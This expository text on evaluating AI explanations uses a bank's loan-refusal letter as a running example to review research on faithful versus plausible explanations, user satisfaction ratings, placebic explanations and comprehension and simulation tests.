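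People given explanations high in both soundness and coverage earned three of the top four scores, including the best, 8.4. Most people given medium levels of both scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that combination to work best. People given high-coverage explanations made more correct statements about the features used (5.5 per person, against 4.3) and fewer incorrect ones (4.6, against 6.3).

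Kulesza and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than soundness, but their design makes this hard to establish, partly because each group had only four or five people. Understanding of how the system chose artists fell as soundness rose, but everyone in the low-soundness group had the overview of the process, and only about half of those with high soundness did. Only the group with high coverage and high soundness correctly described how the system chose songs.

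The least sound explanations also received the three lowest trust scores. One participant could not understand why the system kept going back to loudness. This seems to contradict Herman, since oversimplifying made people suspicious instead of persuading them. But these participants could notice the repetition because they saw similar explanations for several songs, while the loan applicant receives only one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

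### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who study language models usually describe this contrast with the words *faithful* and *plausible*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its result, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces people. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

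They argue that human opinions of an explanation's quality cannot establish its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. One alternative is an erasure test, which removes the inputs that an explanation calls important and checks whether the result changes. In the loan case, removing the card-use penalty reverses the refusal. Removing income's contribution lowers the score to 30 and leaves the refusal in place, so the false letter fails the test regardless of anyone's opinion of it. The test must be used carefully when several causes combine, because removing the late-payment penalty alone also leaves the refusal in place, even though that penalty lowered her score by 8 points.

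An explanation can also be useful because it is implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This explanation revealed that the program had learned quirks of its training data, though readers might have rated the explanation poorly because it seemed silly.

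Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because a simplification always loses information. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of cases, and to decide whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

### Reasoning text from language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and this text can look like a ready-made explanation. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the text people find easiest to follow is also the most useful for training other models. They trained four small models on questions about which events overlapped in time. The training examples used one of four types of reasoning text: the original output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model; summaries of that output;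 explanations written afterwards; or short, correct steps generated by an algorithm.

Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on the original R1 text. But when 100 people, 25 for each type, rated five examples on a five-point scale, they found the R1 text the least interpretable, with an average rating of about 3.4. The algorithm's steps scored between 4.56 and 4.86 on the same questions but were among the least useful for training. The R1 text also scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31 for the algorithm's steps. A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), reports nearly identical averages from a study of the same size and design, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

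The experiment is good evidence that readable text and text useful for training can differ, but it doesn't show which text is most faithful. The "faithfulness" ratings measured whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the supplied facts, which a reader can judge without knowing how the model reached its answer. To test faithfulness, researchers would have to change the steps or the inputs and check whether the answer changed as the text implied.

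Bhambri and colleagues mention OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an example of systems that already show people a summary instead of the full reasoning. The summaries in their study were much easier to follow than the originals, with most interpretability ratings around 4.5, but these ratings do not show that a summary keeps the steps that mattered. If the bank used a language model to write its refusal letters, it should check the stated reasons against the scoring model, even if they sound sensible.

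### Whether a simplified model can explain

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter doubt that simplified models such as LIME's are suitable explanations for the public. They compare these models to scientific ones like Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but a layperson who receives a simplified model without knowing its limits may be misled. Designers also have to balance a model's simplicity, the number of cases it covers and its accuracy.

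According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, everyday explanations work differently because people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect one or two selected causes, and can ask further questions. A counterfactual suits this better because the bank can calculate it exactly from the real model, so the letter's sentence about 55% card use involves no approximation. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a counterfactual covers only one alternative, which may not be the one the reader cares about.

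Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts the comparison with science but draws the opposite conclusion. Critics call these methods mere rationalisations because the simplified model calculates differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher replies that scientific models with the same faults still help people understand why something happens. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, and one model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

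On his account, a deliberate falsehood of this kind, called an idealisation, can make the model simple enough to understand, show which factors make no important difference, and remove real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest. LIME does all three when it sets a minor feature's weight to zero.

Fleisher's argument shows that an inaccurate model can still explain something, but it gives less support to a simplified letter for the public. The signal works because a competent user recognises that the zero is deliberate. An applicant who sees no mention of income can't tell whether it had no effect, helped her slightly or was left out for the bank's convenience. Scientists also know roughly when the gas law holds, whereas Fleisher admits that explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most. The bank therefore still has to meet Mittelstadt and colleagues' condition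 by telling her what the letter leaves out.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, goes further in defending simplicity. He argues that an explanation can often justify a decision without describing the system's inner workings, provided that it resembles the reasons people give for their own actions and tracks the system's behaviour. The false letter fails even this standard, because a higher income would not have changed the applicant's score as the letter implies. Fleisher, using almost the same case, writes that if a lender blames low income, it had better be true that income drove the decision.

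### Short first, with more on request

The bank can put a short explanation first and offer fuller ones to those who want them, so it doesn't have to choose one level of detail for everybody. *ReTrace* (2025) does this for language models' reasoning text. Readers start with an overview of the main phases, which they can expand into summaries and then the original steps.

An experiment in *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) supports the approach. It randomly assigned 32 people to a summary or a detailed explanation of a property recommendation tool, shown either all at once or in steps. People who received the detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques of the tool, and their mental workload was similar to that of people who received summaries. The detailed explanation shown all at once didn't consistently lead to better critiques than a summary.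 The result is promising but needs repeating, because only about eight people saw each version.

Extra layers may not correct a mistaken conclusion that a reader has already drawn from the first. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, had more success when a chatbot told people what the first explanation could not show and then supplied one that could. Each layer of the loan explanation should therefore be true by itself and mention what it omits:

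| Layer | Contents | Limit to mention |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | "We refused your application mainly because you were using 85% of your card limit." | "Mainly" tells her that other things counted. |
| Rest of the letter | The three reasons, the 55% figure, the other data, and how to correct errors or request a review | Her income and the age of her account helped slightly. |
| On request | The table of points, the pass mark and the rule of 0.6 points per percentage point | The figures describe this decision, and the bank may change its model. |

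Many people will never read the third layer. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), a study of how to design AI explanations for people at work, observers noted that users often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. The bank can't rely on later paragraphs to correct a misleading opening.

A simplified explanation also shouldn't make readers ask for essential information. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a study of labels on AI-assisted news, 22 participants preferred detailed labels, and 15 proposed a short label that readers could expand. Participants also complained that one-line labels didn't assure them of human oversight or provide a contact for reporting errors. This supports keeping the instructions for corrections and reviews in the letter itself, as the specification does.

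## Asking users whether they understand

The quickest way to test the loan letter is to ask applicants whether they understand it. Their answers, usually given on a rating scale, measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand. Measured comprehension is how many questions about the letter they answer correctly. Applicants need comprehension to spot an error or decide when to reapply, but many studies of AI explanations rely mainly on ratings.

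### Good explanations and satisfied users

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Independent reviewers, who do not use the system for a real task, judge goodness by answering seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it shows how reliable the system is. The reviewers should not include the people who built the system.

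Satisfaction is how much users "feel that they understand" the system. Users rate it themselves after working with the system and its explanations. The bank could ask a debt adviser to complete the goodness checklist and rejected applicants to complete the satisfaction scale.

The checklist and the scale contain nearly the same questions and differ mainly in who answers them and when. Neither requires anyone to compare the explanation with the model, so the false letter about low income could get full marks on both.

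The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, and users answer each from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). Suppose an applicant gets everything she wants from the loan letter:

| Statement, in short | Her answer |
|---|---|
| I understand how the system works. | 5 |
| The explanation is satisfying. | 5 |
| It has enough detail. | 5 |
| It seems complete. | 5 |
| It tells me how to use the system. | 1 |
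| It is useful to my goals. | 5 |
| It shows me how accurate the system is. | 1 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the system. | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.5** |

Her answers add up to 28 out of 40. The three low scores are reasonable, because she doesn't operate the credit model and the letter was never meant to describe its accuracy. Those three statements suit a loan officer better. The bank should look at her answers one by one, since an average of 3.5 could also come from a letter that was mediocre in every respect.

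Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale in two ways. First, 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the final scale omits it. The remaining statements went together well, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. (Alpha measures how consistently people answer related items, and 1 is the maximum.)

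The researchers then asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The published scale only goes up to 40, so the volunteers may have used the nine-statement draft. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

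Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their study is weak evidence that it can even distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The bad account of cruise control contained errors, but it also mentioned a "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor". Volunteers could have rated it lower because of the jargon without noticing the errors. The study also didn't check whether people who gave higher ratings understood more. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), treats users' satisfaction and their mental models, meaning their own picture of how the system works, as separate things to measure.

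A single satisfaction score can also fail to show what is wrong. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used a German translation of the scale with 196 people. One group saw only accuracy percentages for two image classifiers, while the other also saw a coloured map of the cases each classifier was unsure about. The groups' average satisfaction differed by only 0.11 points on the five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

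Open questions were more informative. Some people liked the map, but its background colours confused others. Most participants without a background in AI had no idea how such a system learns. The bank could act on comments like these, but two similar averages would not show it what to fix.

### Adding text from a language model

Many organisations now consider having a language model put technical explanations into plain English. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested how people react when one does. The study recruited 128 people online in August 2026 and showed them charts explaining seven AI systems, including one for credit risk and one that finds faults in circuit boards. Everyone saw all seven charts twice, once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. Some people got the text the first time and others the second.

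After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Gain | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The last column divides the average gain by how much the gain varied from person to person. Perceived understanding rose for all seven systems, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but their results were much the same. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, produced slightly larger gains.

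The experiment did not test comprehension. Participants did not have to read a value off a chart, predict what a model would do or find a mistake. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an "illusion" of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks for high-stakes uses. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding, but each participant gave both ratings on the same page, so liking the text could have raised both.

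The comparison also does not show what in the text people responded to. The circuit-board example had the largest gain in perceived understanding, and its text mentioned that heatmaps like this one had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a good reason to trust the tool, but it does not explain why the system flagged a particular board.

Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time working out the charts, or many people may have skimmed it. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any text at all, the study would have needed a third version with text of the same length that explained nothing.

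### Reasons that contain no information

Psychologists call an explanation of this kind *placebic*, after the placebo pill. It has the form of a reason but gives the reader no new information. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people accepted such reasons for small inconveniences. A placebic loan letter might read, "We assessed your application carefully against our lending criteria. Because it did not meet them, we were unable to approve the loan." The second sentence contains the word "because", but it only repeats that the bank refused.

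Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a prototype that recommended food. Thirty people in a laboratory, split into three groups, received no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust, but with such small groups the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

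*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger experiment that included a test. The 189 participants, all in the United States, were asked to choose the best age for imaginary retirees to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each. One third received no explanation, one third received a placebic one, and one third received an "actionable" one containing information they could use in later cases.

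For a retiree who should wait until 70, the placebic text said only that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The actionable text said that this person would live a long time and so should claim later to get larger payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without explanations, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

| Group | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
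| Placebic explanation | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.52 |

People who had received actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received placebic ones, which did not help. They also earned significantly larger bonuses than people who had received no explanation, but their advantage over that group in the size of their errors was not statistically significant.

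The paper's abstract states that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but the results support this for only one of the three ratings. Satisfaction with the AI agent was the same in both groups, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Two of the three statements used for that rating were about enjoying the agent, which has little to do with understanding. The actionable group gave slightly higher ratings for how well the practice had prepared them and how much the explanations had helped, but the researchers could show neither a real difference nor equality on these two ratings.

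Placebic explanations don't always work, either. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when people thought they came from a machine. In another study, by Nourani and colleagues, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps had clearly different effects on people's confidence. The evidence supports a limited warning that a good rating may be a response to receiving any explanation at all. The bank can test a placebic version of its letter to find out how far this applies.

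Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

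People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would rate the correct one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. The study measured confidence in an answer rather than understanding of an explanation, but a longer letter might also earn better ratings for its length alone. That is a reason to make the placebic letter as long as the real one.

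### Confidence before and after a test

Readers can also overrate how well they understand an explanation that does contain information. Rozenblit and Keil named this bias the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, then to explain how these worked or answer questions about them. People consistently lowered their ratings afterwards. The bias is stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as baking.

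One suggested cause is that people mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. After reading the loan letter, an applicant can name card use, recent applications and late payments. She may feel that she understands the bank's decision without knowing whether fixing one of them would have been enough to get the loan. Another suggested cause is that it is hard to say what a full explanation would include, so people have no clear standard for judging their own.

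In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in a setting close to the worked example. Participants played private lenders on a website where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. A coloured table showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk for 16 borrowers at a time. Forty people took part with a moderator watching, and 107 did so online by themselves.

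At several points, participants rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. Level 1 meant they could name the features and what the model predicted. Level 4 meant they knew which features mattered more than others. Level 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the features interacted.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
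| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, most of which asked people to predict the model's output for a new borrower. Participants answered an average of 2.85 correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their original ratings of the explanations. The online group's final rating was lower than the one it gave before seeing any explanations.

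The two groups lost confidence at different points. People with a moderator lowered their ratings after writing out an explanation, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. For people online, neither the writing nor the test made a significant difference, and ratings fell only when they saw how many questions they had got wrong. A bank that posts a survey to applicants is in much the same position as the researchers were online, so it can't expect applicants to discover their own mistakes just because it asks them to think harder.

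Some of the final drop in ratings may come from a hard test rather than an illusion of understanding. A person at level 4 claims to know only which features matter most, but six of the questions asked for the predicted risk to within a band of about 20 percentage points. Someone could fail those questions and still have given an honest rating. Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so Chromik and colleagues could not tell whether the explanations had improved measured comprehension. The clearest finding is that people's ratings were unstable and changed when they learned about their own mistakes.

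### Reasons to keep the ratings

Ratings are easier to collect than comprehension test results, which require careful questions, agreed answers and people willing to take the test. The bank could add a rating question to every letter, and applicants could answer it in seconds. A rating can also reveal problems that a test would miss. An applicant who finds the letter cold, tiring or evasive may stop reading or refuse to accept it, even if she could pass a test on its contents. If many applicants say they don't understand, the bank should investigate regardless of their test scores, because those people are likely to give up or call.

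Ratings sometimes track effort, too, as the difficulty ratings in Lage and colleagues' decision-set experiments mostly did.

Users' ratings can also track performance. In the Social Security experiment, people who felt the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors in the test, with a correlation of −0.39 (−1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was −0.32 for the perceived helpfulness of the explanations and close to zero for satisfaction with the agent. This suggests it is better to ask people what an explanation enabled them to do than whether they liked it.

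But these correlations probably make the ratings look more reliable than they are. Participants saw their error and their bonus after every test case and gave their ratings only at the end, so they already knew how well they had done. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflected people's performance more than the quality of the explanations. A loan applicant who rates a letter has had no such feedback and may be a poorer judge of her own understanding. A good rating also would not show that she will make a better decision about her next application.

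### Pairing each rating with a question

The bank can keep the advantages of ratings by pairing each rating with a factual question about the same thing. Hoffman and colleagues similarly advise researchers to collect a confidence rating with every prediction a user makes. For the loan letter, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Recruit 300 people like the bank's applicants and divide them at random into three groups of 100. One group reads a bare refusal, one a placebic letter as long as the real one, and one the real letter. All of them keep their letter throughout, as an applicant would.
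2. Ask everyone for an overall rating of their understanding from 1 to 5, then for their agreement with four specific statements, such as "I know which reason counted most."
3. Ask the four matching questions. Don't reveal the right answers until the end, because Chromik and colleagues' participants changed their ratings once they saw their results.
4. For each statement, subtract the percentage of people who answered correctly from the percentage who agreed that they knew.

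Here are some invented results for the three groups:

| Letter | Average overall rating | Average correct answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Placebic letter | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Real letter | 4.1 | 2.8 |

The placebic letter was rated 0.8 points higher than the bare refusal, although it contained neither the three reasons nor the 55% figure. The real letter, which contained both, was rated 1.2 points higher than the bare refusal. If the bank compared only those two, it might credit the reasons and the figure with the whole gain. The real letter's advantage over the placebic one is only 0.4 points in the ratings, but it is large in the answers.

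The specific statements show where readers of the real letter went wrong:

| Statement | Agreed | Answered correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know the three reasons for the refusal. | 86% | 78% | 8 points |
| I know which reason counted most. | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| I know what level of card use would have led to approval. | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| I know whether I would have got the loan without the late payments. | 80% | 43% | 37 points |

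With 100 readers, the margin of error on the largest gap is about 14 points either way, so that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller gaps may be. The question about late payments has a yes-or-no answer, so people scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The bank should also count individual readers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the gap:

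| Late-payment question | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they knew | 30 | 50 |
| Did not agree | 13 | 7 |

The gap of 37 is the number of people who were confident but wrong (50) minus the number who were right but unsure (13). If there had been 50 of each, the gap would have been zero even though half the readers had misunderstood the letter without realising it.

The bank could then add the sentence "Even without the late payments, we would have refused the loan" and test the letter on 100 new people. Suppose 80% again agree that they know the answer, but 75% now get it right. The gap has fallen from 37 points to 5, although the rating has not changed. If the bank had collected only ratings, it would have concluded that the new sentence made no difference and might have cut it to save space.

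## Testing what users have understood

One question in the bank's invented trial was unfair. The bank asked readers whether they would have got the loan without the late payments, and marked "no" as correct because the model would still have refused. But the first version of the letter didn't include the information readers needed to work this out. A careful reader would have wanted to answer "I can't tell", but the survey didn't offer that choice.

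The bank had confused understanding the explanation with understanding the system. It should check people's answers against the letter to test whether they understand the explanation, and against the model to test whether they understand the system. Someone who reads the false letter about low income and answers "income" has understood the letter but is wrong about the model. Conversely, a loan officer might predict most of the model's refusals without reading the letter.

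If readers score low because they misreport what the letter tells them, the bank should reword it. If they report it correctly but can't predict the model's decisions, the letter is either false or missing something they need.

### Five kinds of question

Suppose the applicant has asked for the full table of points, with the pass mark of 50 and the rule about card use. The bank could test her understanding of it in five ways:

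| Kind of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How many points did your late payments cost you? | 8 |
| Simulation | Someone has the same details as you but 65% card use. What will the model decide? | Refuse, with a score of 44 |
| Verification | The bank says the model approved someone with the same details but 60% card use. Can that be right? | No, the score would be 47 |
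| Effect of a change | What would happen to your score if your card use fell from 85% to 75%? | It would rise by 6 points |
| Limits | How many points would one late payment have cost? | Cannot tell |

The table doesn't show whether the two late payments counted equally, but many people would answer "4" to the last question because the payments together took off 8. That answer is an out-of-scope inference, a conclusion that a reader draws from an explanation that doesn't support it. Someone can make this mistake after getting the other four questions right, so a test without a question about limits won't detect it.

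### Easy to understand, easy to over-read

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested people on what explanations stated and what those explanations left open. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about models that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease.

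Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient, so they could not carry information from one to the next. The feature-importance chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall, rather than for one patient. The decision surface mapped how one patient's result would change as two measurements varied. The other two were a counterfactual explanation and the model itself, shown as a formula or a decision tree.

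For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". With the decision surface, for example, participants had to judge whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven measurements for this patient. The map showed only those two, so participants could not compare them with the other five.

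| Explanation | Correct on the stated information | Correct on the unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the coefficients in the paper's regression. Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on the unstated information for three of the explanations. They had a wrong idea of what those explanations meant, rather than no idea.

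Xuan and colleagues conclude that people over-read the explanations they understand most easily more than the others. The two easiest explanations do have the lowest scores in the last column, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. People over-read the model itself, the hardest of the four to understand, about as often as the easy ones, and the regression showed no significant difference between them. Most of the contrast comes from the counterfactual. The researchers also had to write different statements for each type, and some may have been more tempting than others.

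Another result is better supported and matters more for the bank. With all four explanations, people did better on information that was stated than on information that was left out, and those who did well on the stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. A high comprehension score therefore doesn't show that a reader will avoid drawing conclusions the letter doesn't support.

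Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On stated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, but on unstated information, those who had misread the explanation were more confident. This reversal was statistically significant for the feature-importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two, so an explanation's ease alone did not explain the overconfidence.

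One possible objection to a "cannot infer" option is that people ignore it or use it to avoid thinking. Participants did use it, but too seldom, choosing it an average of 1.9 times in eight questions when it was correct four times.

### How readers fill the gaps

In the Explanation Navigator study, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out where these mistakes come from. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. They read about Alex, an invented applicant who scored 31 when he needed 50 for a higher credit limit. They then saw three explanations of his score, one at a time. These were a feature-importance explanation for Alex alone, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one person's score would change if one feature varied and everything else stayed the same.

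People read the stated information well. When a question went beyond an explanation, they rarely noticed and instead made up a rule for how the explanation worked:

- All nine used the size or shape of the ICE curves to rank the features by importance.
- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
- Four used the feature-importance explanation to decide whether a feature should go up or down.

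Each rule sounds sensible but can fail badly. In the loan model, the curve for card use drops steeply after 55%. An applicant at 50% who ranked her features by steepness might decide that card use was her main problem, although it had not counted against her. One interviewee reasoned that features with negative contributions were too low and needed to increase. By that logic, the applicant with −18 for card use should borrow more on her card. The assumption about counterfactuals happens to give the right answer for this applicant, because card use did count most, but such successes make the habit harder to notice.

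Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly can require knowing hidden details of how they were made. The researchers then put all three explanations, which together contained every answer, on one screen. People tended to stick with the one they liked and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people why the explanation they had started with couldn't answer their question.

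### Stating the limits

Nine interviews can show how a mistake happens but not how common it is, so the researchers followed them with an online experiment. They analysed answers from 316 people. About half saw feature-importance explanations and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group received only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could ask a chatbot questions, and it explained why the current explanation couldn't answer them. The third group's chatbot did this too, then supplied a second explanation that could.

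All participants looked at two sample applicants and then, without the chatbot, took a test on two new ones. Each of the test's ten questions had a "cannot tell from this explanation" option, which was the right answer to six.

| Average score | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated, second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
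| Feature importance, six "cannot tell" questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, six "cannot tell" questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Two of the overall scores for feature importance don't match their subscores. The explanation-only group got 67.6% on the four answerable questions and 28.7% on the other six, which averages 44.3% rather than the reported 49.3%. The same calculation for the last group gives 71.6% instead of 76.0%. The improvement is about 27 percentage points with either set of figures.

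A more important problem is that anyone who answered "cannot tell" to every question would have scored 60%. That is higher than both explanation-only groups and close to the 61.5% in the middle column, so the overall score isn't enough to separate understanding from general caution. With feature importance, though, scores on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% when the chatbot stated the limits, and to 80.4% when it also added an explanation. These scores would have fallen if people had merely become more cautious.

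The chatbot groups had other advantages. The researchers told them to explore what the explanation could and could not show, required them to ask at least five questions per sample applicant, and suggested some questions that closely resembled those on the test. These groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the explanation-only groups. Some of their lead may therefore come from practice or extra time. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups had similar instructions and spent similar amounts of time. On the "cannot tell" questions, adding a second explanation raised scores by another 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves.

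No group in the experiment received the second explanation without a statement of limits, so the claim that people need both rests partly on the nine interviews, where extra explanations alone had not corrected the mistakes. Even the best groups got more than a third of the "cannot tell" questions wrong.

Participants' ratings were a poor measure of what they had understood. Every group rated the explanations about equally easy to understand. With feature importance, people rated the explanation as less detailed when the chatbot only stated its limits, although they understood those limits better. The rating for detail did not drop when the chatbot also gave a second explanation.

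This supports having the loan letter tell applicants where to find the information it leaves out. "This letter does not show how many points you lost for each reason" is true but unhelpful, so the bank should add that the applicant can ask for the full table.

### Predicting the system

Simulation tests are older than questions about limits. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), DARPA, the US defence research agency, defined an explanation's usefulness by whether it let a user predict the model's behaviour. Early results were discouraging. In a 2018 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, described in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about it.

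Some early tests had a basic flaw, because the explanation gave the answer away. LIME, for instance, can display the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and anyone who sees "92% positive" can predict the output without understanding anything. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to prevent this. For forward simulation, they proceeded as follows:

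1. Students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for new cases.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the new cases again, and the researchers measured the improvement.

In the counterfactual version, students saw a case, the model's output and, in the second round, an explanation. They then predicted the output for an altered copy of the case. Hase and Bansal included as many cases that the model had got right as cases it had got wrong, so nobody could do well just by giving the true answer.

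They tested five kinds of explanation on models that classified film reviews and models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME improved users' predictions of the income models' outputs by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case improved users' counterfactual predictions by about 10 points, with an interval of 1 to 18. None of the other effects was clear. The paper reports twenty overlapping comparisons, so chance alone could have produced one significant result, and neither of these two results is secure.

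The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. A combination of several methods was among the best rated but had no clear benefit.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) criticised this design because everyone predicted the same cases twice, always with explanations the second time, so people might have improved through practice. With 1,150 online participants, the study could use separate groups instead. Some people studied pictures and a classifier's outputs without explanations, some also saw heatmaps of the areas the classifier had relied on, and a control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier. Everyone then predicted the classifier's output for new pictures without heatmaps.

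How much the heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's output depended on the task. One classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. Without explanations, people predicted its output correctly 56% to 66% of the time over three rounds, while those who had studied the best heatmaps got 78% to 86%. On a difficult leaf-recognition task, the best methods improved accuracy by only about 13% relative to having no explanation. On everyday photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified, none of the six methods helped overall. A heatmap is very informative when it shows that the classifier relied on the snow, but much less so when it highlights the right object and the classifier's answer is still wrong.

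Later researchers have used the same design to test explanations based on concepts. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 465 participants in which its method helped people significantly more than two older ones in two of three tasks. But in the task of telling otters from beavers, people without any explanation were already right 84% to 92% of the time, and those who used one of the older methods did slightly worse, so doing better than that older method would not by itself show that an explanation helps.

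Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during the test because the heatmaps could have given away the answers. This makes sense when testing whether people have learned how a classifier works, but it also tests memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned. The bank's readers keep their letter during the test, so they don't have to remember what it says.

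### Whether simulation suits large models

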